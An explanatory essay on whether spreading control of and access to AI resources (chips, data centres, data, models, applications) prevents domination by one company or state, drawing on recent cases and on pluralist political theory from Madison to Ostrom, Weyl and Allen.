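# Pluralism in the Control of AI: Does Spreading Access Prevent Domination by One Actor?

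## What does pluralism in the control of AI mean?

Pluralism in technology governance is the view that many independent groups, rather than one, should control an important technology. In artificial intelligence, this means control of chips, data centres, cloud computing, data, trained models, and the applications built on those models. Pluralists want several companies, states, public bodies or communities to own these resources or help make the rules for them, so that none can dominate the rest.

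Plural control of AI means that several independent actors own AI resources or set the rules for them. It differs from plural access, which means that many actors can use AI resources, regardless of who owns them or sets the rules. If one company supplies water to every household in a town, the town has plural access to water but not plural control of it.

### The layers of AI resources

Writers usually describe the AI industry as a stack in which each layer depends on the ones beneath, but they divide it differently. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) uses the five layers listed by the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives data its own layer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, extends the stack down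 to minerals and finds that concentration rises towards the raw inputs. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, instead describe a network of organisations, because one company often works at several layers. They call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The organisation that receives those inputs is downstream, and its dependence gives the supplier power.

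Chip design and manufacture are separate businesses. Nvidia and AMD design chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. At this layer, owning means holding the designs, factories or machines, and using means buying finished chips. If a seller or its government cuts a buyer off, the buyer keeps the chips it has but can get no more, so the harm builds up over years. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that withholding works so well here because chips are physical objects, few firms can make them, and supply is slow to expand, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. They rate computing power high on "excludability", the ease of keeping someone out, and data and trained models medium. They also discuss remote enforcement through the hardware, which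 could let a controller restrict chips already sold.

A data centre puts thousands of such chips in one building, with power and cooling. Its owner can train models there or rent the machines out, which is called cloud computing, and most AI development runs on rented chips. A customer can lose access within minutes if the owner closes the account or the building fails. On 3 September 2026 three rival developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, reported problems within an hour and a half of one another, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents capacity to Anthropic, disclosed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners". A common cause remained unconfirmed, and some users guessed that OpenAI had been overloaded by customers switching from the other two. Under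 either explanation, the three were not fully independent backups for one another.

Owning data can mean holding the copyright or possessing records with a legal right to keep them. Using data means training a model on it or letting a model consult it. Nobody can take data back from a person who already has a copy, so cutting off access matters mainly for data that keeps accumulating, such as this year's patient records, and for data that a customer has stored in a supplier's system and cannot easily get out. Garrido-Merchán describes two ways of sharing control of data. In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data in the interests of the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the work of curating and analysing it.

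A trained model is a file of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a computer applies to produce text, images or decisions. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer models. Developers let others use their models in two main ways:

- Open weights: the developer releases the numbers, and others run and alter the model on their own machines.
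- Structured access: people use the model through a controlled service, and the file stays with the developer.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes the control a developer keeps by offering a model as a controlled service. The developer can monitor use, block a user, change the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It cannot reliably do any of this once others have the weights. Even weights released only to a limited group may leak. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone leaked the weights a week later.

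Under structured access, providers also routinely withdraw models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working through its standard programming interface on 11 December 2026 (TecAdmin, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026*, 2026). Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) stop working the same day, and the customers who paid to adapt them cannot run them without OpenAI.

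An application is a product that uses a model for a particular job, and an agent is an application that takes actions itself, such as editing files or placing orders. The owner of an application decides what it does and what it costs, and users organize their daily work around it. Losing access can stop that work even when nobody intended harm. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot for students and parents. By July its supplier, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and Ed was offline, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*

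### Four things that can be plural

At any layer, one can ask who owns the resource, who may use it, who sets its rules, and whose values and designs it reflects. The answers often differ. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes the democratisation of AI use, development, profits and governance, and warns against equating wide access with a say in decisions. A public with a real say might vote to restrict access. Drug-discovery software, for instance, can also find new toxins. Few people need to operate it, and everyone can benefit from the medicines, so a fair public process could well restrict it to a small number of licensed users, even though more people would then have a say in the rules.

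The opposite combination, plural use under concentrated control, is more familiar. Imagine a model with a billion users, all of whom reach it through one company's service. The company alone owns the weights, writes the terms, decides which requests the model refuses and chooses when to retire it. Open weights would change part of this. Shevlane, borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, says that someone with unrestricted access gains a *freedom* to use the technology as she likes but no *power* over how others use it. She can ignore the company's terms, but she still has no vote on common standards, which may become harder to keep because everyone else can ignore them too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) accordingly reserves the word "democratic" for AI whose development, alignment (fitting its behaviour to human aims) and governance have been substantively influenced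 or controlled by democratic systems.

One state can decide whether people in many countries may use an AI model, even when a private company owns it. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, and because the company could not reliably check every user's nationality, it suspended the model worldwide. It also suspended a second new model, Mythos 5, but left the rest, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian outlet am.ee, reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause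 had affected customers in Britain and raised the matter of technological sovereignty.

Garrido-Merchán classifies rule-making by who decides. In a market the owner decides, and under state regulation a public authority does. In a commons, a resource that a community governs for itself, most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A company that surveys its users and then decides as it pleases does not meet this condition.

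AI systems can reflect a narrow range of values and design choices even when they have many owners, for example if a hundred firms build on the same base model. Seger and colleagues report the concern that a few laboratories with a narrow range of staff make products for the whole world, and that these products work less well for some groups than for others. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, was an attempt to include a broader range of people in development. More than 1,000 volunteers developed it over a year, coordinated by the company Hugging Face and with funding from the French government. The design work was about as plural as such work gets, but the volunteers still needed publicly granted supercomputers.

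The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates the concentration of AI development, of the services that host AI, and of control over what AI systems are told to do. It treats the three as independent, and finds control fairly diffuse because so many users direct the systems they rent. A commenter replied that the three are linked, because whoever dominates development or hosting can cut users off. The essayist answered that hosts need their customers' money, and that contracts and law could bind a host much as they bind a bank that holds someone's account. This reasonably explains why a host would usually leave its customers alone. It is less convincing for a government, which does not depend on those customers' fees, and the essayist acknowledged that the state might turn out to have had real control all along. The Fable 5 order also suggests this, since users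 directed the model freely until the US government objected.

### Domination and capture

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, without being able to control or escape that power, even if the other never uses it. A dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool, illustrates the last part of this definition. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the tool. It proposed 12 November as the last day and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI then let the deadline pass and signed a new agreement in December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor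 never lost access to the existing models, but for three months it had to plan around a decision that belonged to another company.

Whether this amounted to domination depends on how easily Cursor could have done without OpenAI. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that he had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure", but he also put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for its own models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). With such alternatives, the threat was more a nuisance than a danger. But Anthropic is no more neutral than OpenAI. The newsletter article *Access Revoked* notes that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted access to its models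 for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, and two months later revoked OpenAI's own access. Adding a second supplier makes a customer less dependent on the first, but the second can also cut it off.

Capture occurs when a public body or shared institution comes to serve a private or factional interest, as when a regulator shapes its safety rules to suit the largest developer. Cen and colleagues list regulatory capture among the worries raised by deals between leading AI companies. Capture removes a check on the powerful, but it can leave access as wide as before, and users may not notice.

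### A hospital network and its supplier

An imaginary public hospital network buys two services from one AI supplier. One is a triage agent that ranks arriving patients by urgency based on their symptoms. The other is an application that writes up consultations, files the notes and finds them again when a doctor asks. Both run on a frontier model under structured access, in a data centre that the supplier rents from someone else.

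Every doctor and nurse in the network can use the system, so access inside the hospitals is plural, but little else is. The supplier chooses the model version, the price and the permitted uses. Its engineers have also decided, perhaps without much thought, how the triage agent ranks a patient who has waited a long time against a new arrival in greater pain. The network's managers can complain about that choice, but they cannot change it unless the contract gives them a say, and patients have even less influence.

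The effects of a cut-off would depend on where it began. If chip sales to the supplier's landlord stopped, the hospitals might notice only rising prices and slower service. If the data centre failed, staff would have to do triage on paper that same morning. If the developer retired the model, the network would also lose the version it had tuned to its own patients, and staff would have to test a replacement before trusting it with emergencies. A foreign government could suspend the service, as happened with Fable 5, or the supplier could go bankrupt, as in Los Angeles. Even if none of this happens, managers who know they could not switch within a year may accept a price rise, or a new clause on patient data, that they would otherwise refuse.

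The network has several possible remedies, with different effects. A contract with a second supplier would give it more systems to use. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would give it something to own, though it would have to maintain it. A seat on the body that approves changes to the triage rules would give it a say in those rules, even if it owned nothing.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

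The claim that spreading AI protects people from domination has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that once enough actors can use AI resources, no company, state or person can dominate the others. The weak form is that plural access makes domination less likely or less severe under stated conditions. For the hospital network, those conditions might be that a second supplier exists, that staff could switch to it within hours, and that it does not share a data centre or a government with the first.

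One clear counterexample would disprove the strong form, and the Fable 5 suspension may be one, since a single state ended access even though it was very wide. A defender can reply that users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its rivals. That is a good answer for someone drafting emails but a poor one for a hospital that has tested its triage on only one model. Shevlane also argues that wider availability may strengthen those who are already strong. He points out that anyone can buy handcuffs, but the power to make arrests stays with the police, and that an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

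The weak form is consistent with all of these cases, but defending it takes more careful evidence. Its defenders have to specify the conditions and compare what happened with what would have happened under narrower access. They also have to say which layer they mean. For example, ten competing triage products would protect the hospital network well against a supplier's bankruptcy, but hardly at all against a power cut if all ten ran in the same building.

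## Why have political thinkers wanted power divided?

Most arguments for dividing power are much older than AI, and they address different concerns. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, feared a majority that would vote away the rights of everyone else. The English pluralists of the early twentieth century feared a state that treated churches and trade unions as its own creations. Later writers, such as the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, doubted that one central authority could know enough to govern well. Their remedies depend on different conditions, some of which are hard to meet in the AI industry.

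### Factions and offices

Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) while the states were deciding whether to adopt the Constitution. He defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that goes against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He argues that no government can prevent factions without abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. Their most common source is the unequal distribution of property, which sets creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers.

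Madison expects a minority faction to lose votes, so he fears a majority faction, which can oppress people by lawful means. His remedy is a larger republic. A larger country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together. He adds that people who know their purpose is dishonest trust each other less as the number of accomplices grows.

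This protection depends on distance and on voting. Distance already offered less protection by 1831, when the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States. His *Democracy in America* describes how a citizen of Massachusetts called for a convention against the import tariff, and how the press spread the call from Maine to New Orleans in a few days. For AI, the dependence on voting is the more serious weakness, because a company that controls something everyone needs can set its terms without winning an election, even if its owners are a small minority.

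In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposes dividing government itself to guard against the danger that officials pose. Legislators, the executive and judges should have as little part as possible in appointing one another, and none should depend on another for pay. Otherwise, he says, their independence is only nominal. Officials in each branch also need the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. A president who wants to stay important will defend the presidency's powers, and his ambition will check the ambition of Congress. Because the legislature is naturally the strongest branch, Madison splits it into two chambers elected in different ways. Dividing power between the national government and the states as well gives citizens what he calls a "double security".

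By this standard, having several offices is not enough. A company's safety board would fail the standard if the chief executive appointed its members and set their pay. Branches of government can fail it too. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Congress checks a president much less when the president's party controls it, because legislators' ambitions are then tied to the party rather than to Congress.

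### Associations between the citizen and the state

Tocqueville shared Madison's fear of the majority but looked for protection outside government. Once a party becomes dominant in a democracy, he wrote, it controls every public office. Aristocracies had nobles strong enough to resist a ruler. Citizens of a democracy are equal and individually weak, so they have to combine to gain that strength. A political association lets a minority show its numbers and find the arguments most likely to win over the majority. Tocqueville also valued associations with no political purpose, such as those that founded schools and hospitals, because they taught people to act together. If government took over such work, people would lose the habit of combining and would need government even more.

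Tocqueville warned that associations become dangerous when a party has no hope of winning a majority and so prepares to fight instead of persuading. He thought European associations were often run like armies, and that their leaders could oppress the members more than the government they opposed did. Even the peaceful American convention of 1831 probably encouraged the revolt against the tariff laws the following year.

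Three English writers of the early twentieth century went further: John Neville Figgis, a priest and historian, Harold Laski, a political theorist, and G. D. H. Cole, a socialist. They rejected the doctrine that the state is the source of all authority and that other groups exist by its permission. Figgis's main example in *Churches in the Modern State* (1913) was a lawsuit over the property of the Free Church of Scotland. Most of the church joined another Presbyterian church in 1900, but a small minority refused and claimed all the property. The House of Lords ruled for the minority in 1904 because it held that the majority had abandoned the church's founding principles, and Parliament had to pass a law the next year to divide the property. Figgis objected that the judges had treated the church as a trust with permanently fixed terms rather than a living body that could change its mind.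 He wanted the law to recognise that such groups have a life of their own, and the state to keep order among them.

Laski developed a general theory of divided loyalty, arguing that people obey their church, union or profession as well as their government, and that the government has to earn their obedience in competition with these groups. Cole wanted to divide representation. He argued in *Social Theory* (1920) that one person can represent another only in a particular role, such as worker or consumer, so each role should have its own elected body. In the imaginary hospital network, nurses would elect one body and patients another, and both would have a say in how the triage agent ranks new arrivals.

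Pluralists had to explain who would settle disagreements between these bodies. Figgis left this to the state, and Cole gave it to a joint body drawn from the others, with powers of coercion. Critics could fairly say that both had brought back the sovereign they set out to remove. Laski came to doubt pluralism for a different reason. In a new introduction to *A Grammar of Politics* in 1938, he wrote that pluralists had underestimated how far the state serves the class that owns the means of production. If he was right, dividing authority among groups achieves little unless ownership changes too.

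### Plural values and plural power

The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin is also known as a pluralist, but his pluralism concerns values. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that genuine human goods, such as liberty and equality, conflict and cannot be ranked on a common scale. A society may have to give up some of one good to gain more of another, and the loss is real even when the choice is right.

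This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the one correct ordering of values and wants to impose it, but it does not by itself require many centres of power. An autocrat could accept everything Berlin says and leave people free to live by different values. Berlin granted that freedom from interference can exist under an autocrat, and he cited the view that creative people had been freer in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies. Similarly, one company could let users adjust its model to many moral outlooks while keeping sole control of it. Conversely, a hundred independent authorities can all enforce the same creed.

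An argument from plural values to divided power needs another premise. One possibility is that people have a right to make hard choices between goods for themselves, which they lack if they can choose only while a ruler permits it. Another is that any single holder of power will eventually impose its own preferences. Both are plausible, but the second is a claim about how powerful people behave, so it needs evidence from politics.

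### Who governed New Haven?

For *Who Governs?* (1961), the American political scientist Robert Dahl traced who had proposed, blocked and won decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that mostly different people led in each area, with the mayor as the main exception. Some people had far more money, social standing or official power than others, but a person who had a lot of one often had little of another. Dahl called these "dispersed inequalities". He also noted that most citizens used little of the influence available to them, but that they could use more if something threatened them, and elected officials knew this.

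In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl extended the argument to whole countries. A polyarchy is a regime in which most adults can take part in politics and opponents can openly compete with the government for office. Dahl argued that a government is likely to tolerate opponents when it would lose more by suppressing them. Dividing wealth and the means of violence among many groups makes suppression harder. A polyarchy is therefore unlikely to last where one group controls both the army and people's livelihoods.

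E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, had already questioned whether competing groups balance one another. He argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that organised groups do compete, but that they speak mainly for business and the better off, and that probably 90 per cent of people cannot take part. He also thought that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it, so the weaker side in a private dispute gains by drawing in bystanders, which the stronger side wants to prevent. A hospital that negotiates alone with its AI supplier may lose a dispute that it would win if patients and legislators heard about it.

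Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's method in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that a researcher who studies only open decisions will miss the power to keep a matter from coming up for decision. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or expects no support. The head of the college prevails without acting, and anyone reading the minutes would find no conflict.

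Dahl's defenders replied that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. Matthew Crenson addressed this objection in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a pollution law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962, although the company did little openly to prevent a law. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to delay one. The towns also differed in other ways, such as the strength of their party organisations, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that power can have an effect without open action, and that it is more effective when one company holds it, which supports pluralism.

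The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some interests never organise. A member of a group will pay for lobbying alone only if its own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost. Suppose a rule change is worth $30 million to a group and lobbying for it costs $6 million. If three companies share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the whole cost. If a million users share it, each gains $30, and nobody has a reason to pay. Large groups can still organise if they offer members something extra or can compel them to join, as some trade unions do. Madison expected the majority to outvote a minority faction, but on Olson's account a small group with a lot at stake will often beat a large one.

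Business has a further advantage that does not depend on lobbying. Charles Lindblom, Dahl's colleague at Yale, pointed out in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies leave most jobs and investment to private companies. A politician who wants to stay in office needs companies to invest, and so has to offer terms they will accept, even if no company makes a threat. But David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost many fights over consumer and environmental laws from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. He argued that people demand more of business when they feel confident about the economy. Lindblom's argument is therefore strongest when voters and politicians fear losing investment.

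Dahl came to accept much of this criticism. In *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), he argued that democracy needs independent organisations, but that these can also entrench inequality, distort the public agenda and take control of public matters away from voters. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he proposed that employees should govern their own firms, because the people who run a company have power over others much as a government does. He still believed power should be spread among many holders, but he also wanted to change who owned and ran the largest companies.

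### Polycentric governance and the Valencia water court

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for a metropolitan area with many formally independent centres of decision. Reformers at the time considered overlapping local governments chaotic and wanted to merge them. The three replied that such centres can work as a system if they compete, contract with one another and have somewhere to resolve their conflicts. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the reformers' view by comparing police departments. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. For shared services such as crime laboratories, however, areas with only a few providers did better, so the best number of providers depended on the service.

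Her best-known work concerns shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation water, where each user has a reason to take too much. Olson's argument suggests that many users will fail to restrain themselves. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined places where they had succeeded, including the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain. Farmers there have made their own rules for water for at least 550 years. The river Turia feeds several main canals, and the farmers on each canal form a community. Water rights belong to the land, and farms take water in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take all he needs, provided he wastes none. If he misses his turn, he must wait for the next round.

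The farmers on each canal elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. He enforces the rules and employs guards to patrol. On Thursdays the syndics sit together outside the cathedral as the Tribunal de las Aguas, or water court. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once under the rules of the canal concerned. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the decision, consistent with Madison's principle that nobody should judge his own cause. Afterwards the syndics may meet again to coordinate the canals when water runs low. Ostrom calls such layers of organisation "nested enterprises".

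Monitoring takes little effort because a farmer waiting for his turn can watch both the farmers ahead of him and the guards. In Castellón, which had a similar system, surviving books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Farmers themselves brought about a third of the cases. Ostrom estimates that the farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, against 200 recorded cases, or less than 1 per cent. Guards must have missed some thefts, but she points out that even four times as many would leave a remarkable record of compliance. Most fines were very small, so a farmer who broke the rules once in a desperate week had little cause for resentment.

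In its *History*, the Water Tribunal of the Vega of Valencia describes a member who, when someone brought a complaint against him, took off his robe, sat with the accused, and returned to the bench after the judgment. The tribunal also claims that nobody has ever needed the ordinary courts to enforce one of its rulings, though it is not a neutral source on its own success. For *Encounters with the moral economy of water*, a more independent source, Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador (2014) did fieldwork in Valencia between 2004 and 2013, partly because earlier researchers had relied heavily on official records. They too found very little conflict, and noted that the tribunal rarely has a formal complaint to consider.

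Their account also shows how much lies outside the court's control. The court can decide which farmer was entitled to the water, but Moncada, a large community upstream of the others that irrigates slightly more than half of the area, has its own tribunal. The court also has no authority over the three dams that regulate the river before it reaches any of the canals, or over the growth of the city, which has spread over the fields. The communities that take part in the court irrigated 6,329 hectares in 1965 and 3,792 in 2009, and one of them, Mestalla, shrank from 900 hectares to 116.

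### Decentralists, liberals and the production of AI

A more radical tradition would move power down to small communities and leave little above them. Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a nineteenth-century French anarchist, wanted workers to control production and local communes to federate by contract, each keeping more power than it gave away. Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, argued that some technologies concentrate power by their nature. He contrasted tools that people can understand and repair with huge systems that people have to serve. Murray Bookchin, an American social theorist, proposed town assemblies that would decide by direct vote and join federations but keep the final say.

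Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* rejects current demands for community-owned AI, which it traces to these writers. The institute, which runs fellowships and funds AI prototypes, asks who would count as the community and what would stop an articulate minority from taking it over. Communities would also need computing power, common standards and someone to settle disputes, and the institute doubts that voluntary agreement could supply these. It adds that small models may never provide public benefits on the scale of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

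These are strong practical objections. The institute's charge that the tradition is nostalgic for small-scale life is weaker against Bookchin, whose essay *Towards a Liberatory Technology* (1965) welcomed automation as a way to free people from toil. The institute's essay also gives too little attention to an idea from Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest, who argued that cars gain a "radical monopoly" when cities spread out so far that people can no longer walk where they need to go. Having more car makers does not restore the option of walking. Similarly, if hospitals reorganised around AI until staff could no longer do triage without it, a second supplier would not restore the option of working without AI.

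The Cosmos Institute prefers the tradition of Madison, Tocqueville and Elinor Ostrom. It wants many institutions, each with limited authority, to set rules for the use of AI in the fields their members know. Oncologists, for example, would govern AI in cancer medicine. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy the tool. Developers would then have to satisfy many bodies, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. States would still handle matters such as the security of frontier models' weights.

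This would help the hospital network, since its managers would no longer have to judge the triage agent alone. But professional bodies have interests of their own. One commenter on the essay warned that taxi drivers might declare a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Valencia's farmers lived with the results of their own rules, whereas rules made by a doctors' association largely affect patients. The institute warns that community assemblies could be captured but hardly considers the same risk for professions. Its claim that none of these checks requires a legislature to act is also doubtful, since a medical licence matters mainly because the law forbids people to practise without one.

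The institute presents the water court as a higher tier that settles disputes between communities and provides baseline rules. But in Ostrom's account, the court's judges are the elected heads of the canals, and they apply the rules each canal has made for itself. A state agency that set rules for both doctors and AI companies would be a very different kind of authority, so Valencia's success is little evidence that it would work.

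The largest gap, which the institute admits, is that a handful of companies control the most powerful models, and checks on how people use those models cannot change that. Doctors control no part of a frontier model's production, unlike Valencia's farmers, who governed the canals that supplied them. Tocqueville saw a similar problem in the factories of his time. Large factories could produce more cheaply, so their owners gained power over increasingly dependent workers even while society became more equal. He thought this new aristocracy less dangerous than the old ones, because its members had no common purpose and no worker was tied to a particular master. But he warned that if permanent inequality ever returned, it would come through industry.

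The institute still expects its many institutions to put pressure on developers together. This could work if the developers need the institutions' business and the institutions have alternatives. Otherwise, a licensing body can tell its doctors to stop using a model, but it cannot make the developer change it or keep it running.

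## What do technology pluralists propose for AI?

The economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang and the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen want to change both what AI developers build and who makes the rules for it. They think digital technology should help different groups of people work together, and that trying to build one machine that can do everything threatens that aim. They and their collaborators have also designed or promoted new ways of voting, funding and deliberating, some of which have been used at scale.

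### Weyl's principles

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) describes pluralism as a philosophy that helps diverse social groups flourish and cooperate. He divides it into two parts. Institutional pluralism is the view that groups such as churches, unions and cities are important in themselves, and that no one group, even the nation or humanity as a whole, should be central. Epistemic pluralism is the view that no single rational method or ranking of merit can find the best way to order society. One of his examples is his own field, economics, which assumes scarce private goods and rational individuals, while sociology starts from shared goods and groups. He adds that attempts to join two such fields usually produce a third.

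He derives five principles, which he applies to both institutions and ideas:

- Recognition: a social group has a formal standing beyond the sum of its members.
- Subsidiarity: a group decides matters that mainly concern it, and broader bodies deal mostly with relations between groups.
- Neutrality: the groups broadly agree that the rules between them favour nobody.
- Cooperation across diversity: a proposal with support from many different groups counts for more, even if the amount of individual support is the same.
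- Adaptation: the set of recognised groups changes as society changes.

In the imaginary hospital network, recognition would give nurses and patients separate standing in decisions about the triage agent. Under cooperation across diversity, a change backed by 60 nurses and 60 patients would outweigh one backed by 120 nurses. Adaptation would let dialysis patients gain separate standing too if other patients kept overlooking them.

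Adaptation matters because fixed shares of power can remain in place after the society they were designed for has changed. Lebanon, which Weyl cites as an example of power-sharing between religious groups, kept a ratio of six Christian seats in parliament to five Muslim ones, based on a 1932 census, until the agreement that ended its civil war. Weyl also warns that groups can be run as dictatorships. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a system of representation by industry for Mussolini. Weyl therefore requires groups to answer to their members.

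Weyl's case for cooperation across diversity is partly statistical. People in the same group hear the same news and make the same mistakes, so their votes partly repeat one another. Independent votes tend to cancel out, so their typical net effect grows only with the square root of their number. A bloc of 100 voters therefore has about as much influence as 10,000 independent voters. Weyl concludes that votes from a tightly connected group should count for less than their number suggests.

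This could harm a small minority that votes together for its own protection. Someone also has to decide which voters are connected. Weyl himself worries that technical experts could design rules that look neutral but serve their own interests. He hopes researchers will find a few rules that work well under many different assumptions, which would leave less room for manipulation. That is a reasonable research aim, but the rules are hard to call neutral until someone achieves it.

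### Collaboration and domination

*What is ⿻?*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the 2024 book by Weyl, Tang and many online contributors, defines plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". A longer definition has three parts. The descriptive part, from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, is that people belong to many overlapping groups, and that society is neither a crowd of separate individuals nor a single mass. The normative part, from Allen, is that diversity can fuel conflict or progress, and that societies succeed largely by turning it to progress. The prescriptive part, from Tang, is that engineers should build digital technology to help societies do this. The Mandarin word *shuwei*, used in Tang's ministerial title, means both "digital" and "plural".

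Collaboration alone does not prevent domination, since groups can work together on terms the strongest one sets. Allen's political theory deals with this problem more directly. In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), she argues that private freedoms and the right to take part in government are both essential. She objects that liberals since John Rawls have protected the right less firmly than the freedoms, as if people could trade it for prosperity. Her principle of "difference without domination" accepts that free people will live, associate and earn differently, but forbids those differences from giving some people control over others. She calls her theory "power-sharing liberalism" because everyone must have a real share in political power, and she applies it to the economy and social life as well.

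On this view, a supplier may own a far better model than the hospital network could build, but it may not use that advantage to impose a new contract clause on patient data whenever it likes. This test is stricter than plural access, but a single large owner could pass it if those affected had effective control over the owner's conduct.

Allen also wants a "connected society", in which people often form ties across lines of class, race and religion. Without such ties, people with access to good jobs and information tend to share it with others like themselves. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), she and several colleagues applied power-sharing liberalism to AI. They argued that governments should not only manage AI's risks but also invest heavily in public goods, skilled officials and democracy.

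### Does the pursuit of general intelligence concentrate power?

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu, Allen, Weyl and three colleagues traced the concentration of power in AI to the goal that its leading developers had chosen. They examined the missions of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory and identified three shared commitments: to match and surpass human abilities, to make machines autonomous and, as a practical result, to centralise money and decisions.

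Technology pluralists reason that a developer who wants to demonstrate autonomous intelligence must show that the machine, rather than the people around it, does the work. The developer therefore puts as many resources as possible into the machine and involves as few people as possible, which leaves a small group directing a vast amount of capital. Siddarth and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, amounted to roughly as much money per employee as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI was building software while the Soviet planners were trying to run an economy.

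Technology pluralists want technology that complements people, involves them in setting its goals, and lets different approaches build on one another. They cite AlphaFold as one good example, because it does something people do badly and helps medical researchers with what they do well. They also propose that communities whose data trains a model should have a collective say in its design and a share of the profits, and that developers should report how their products affect the distribution of economic and political power.

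Some of the paper's assumptions now look weaker. Siddarth and colleagues saw little support for the idea that intelligence is a general ability, and emphasised that different tasks call for different designs. General-purpose language models have since learned to write software, answer medical questions and operate computers. In July 2025, such models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Human intelligence may still be social, as the paper argues, and these models learned from the writing of millions of people, but it is now hard to argue that the general-purpose approach cannot make technical progress.

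Progress in AI also weakens one of their economic arguments. They held that automation does the most harm when a machine is about as good as a worker, because it then replaces the worker without adding much output. They expected improvements well above human level to be beneficial. If AI becomes much better than people at many jobs, it will be harder to argue that automation wastes resources, even if workers still lose income and bargaining power.

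The argument about power does not depend on any of this. Whether or not they succeed, a few people are directing huge resources towards a goal that the public did not choose, and success would make them more powerful. Siddarth and colleagues also distrusted promises to redistribute the wealth from AI later, because the companies making those promises did little to share power in the meantime. More capable AI would increase the value of what was promised without making the promises easier to enforce.

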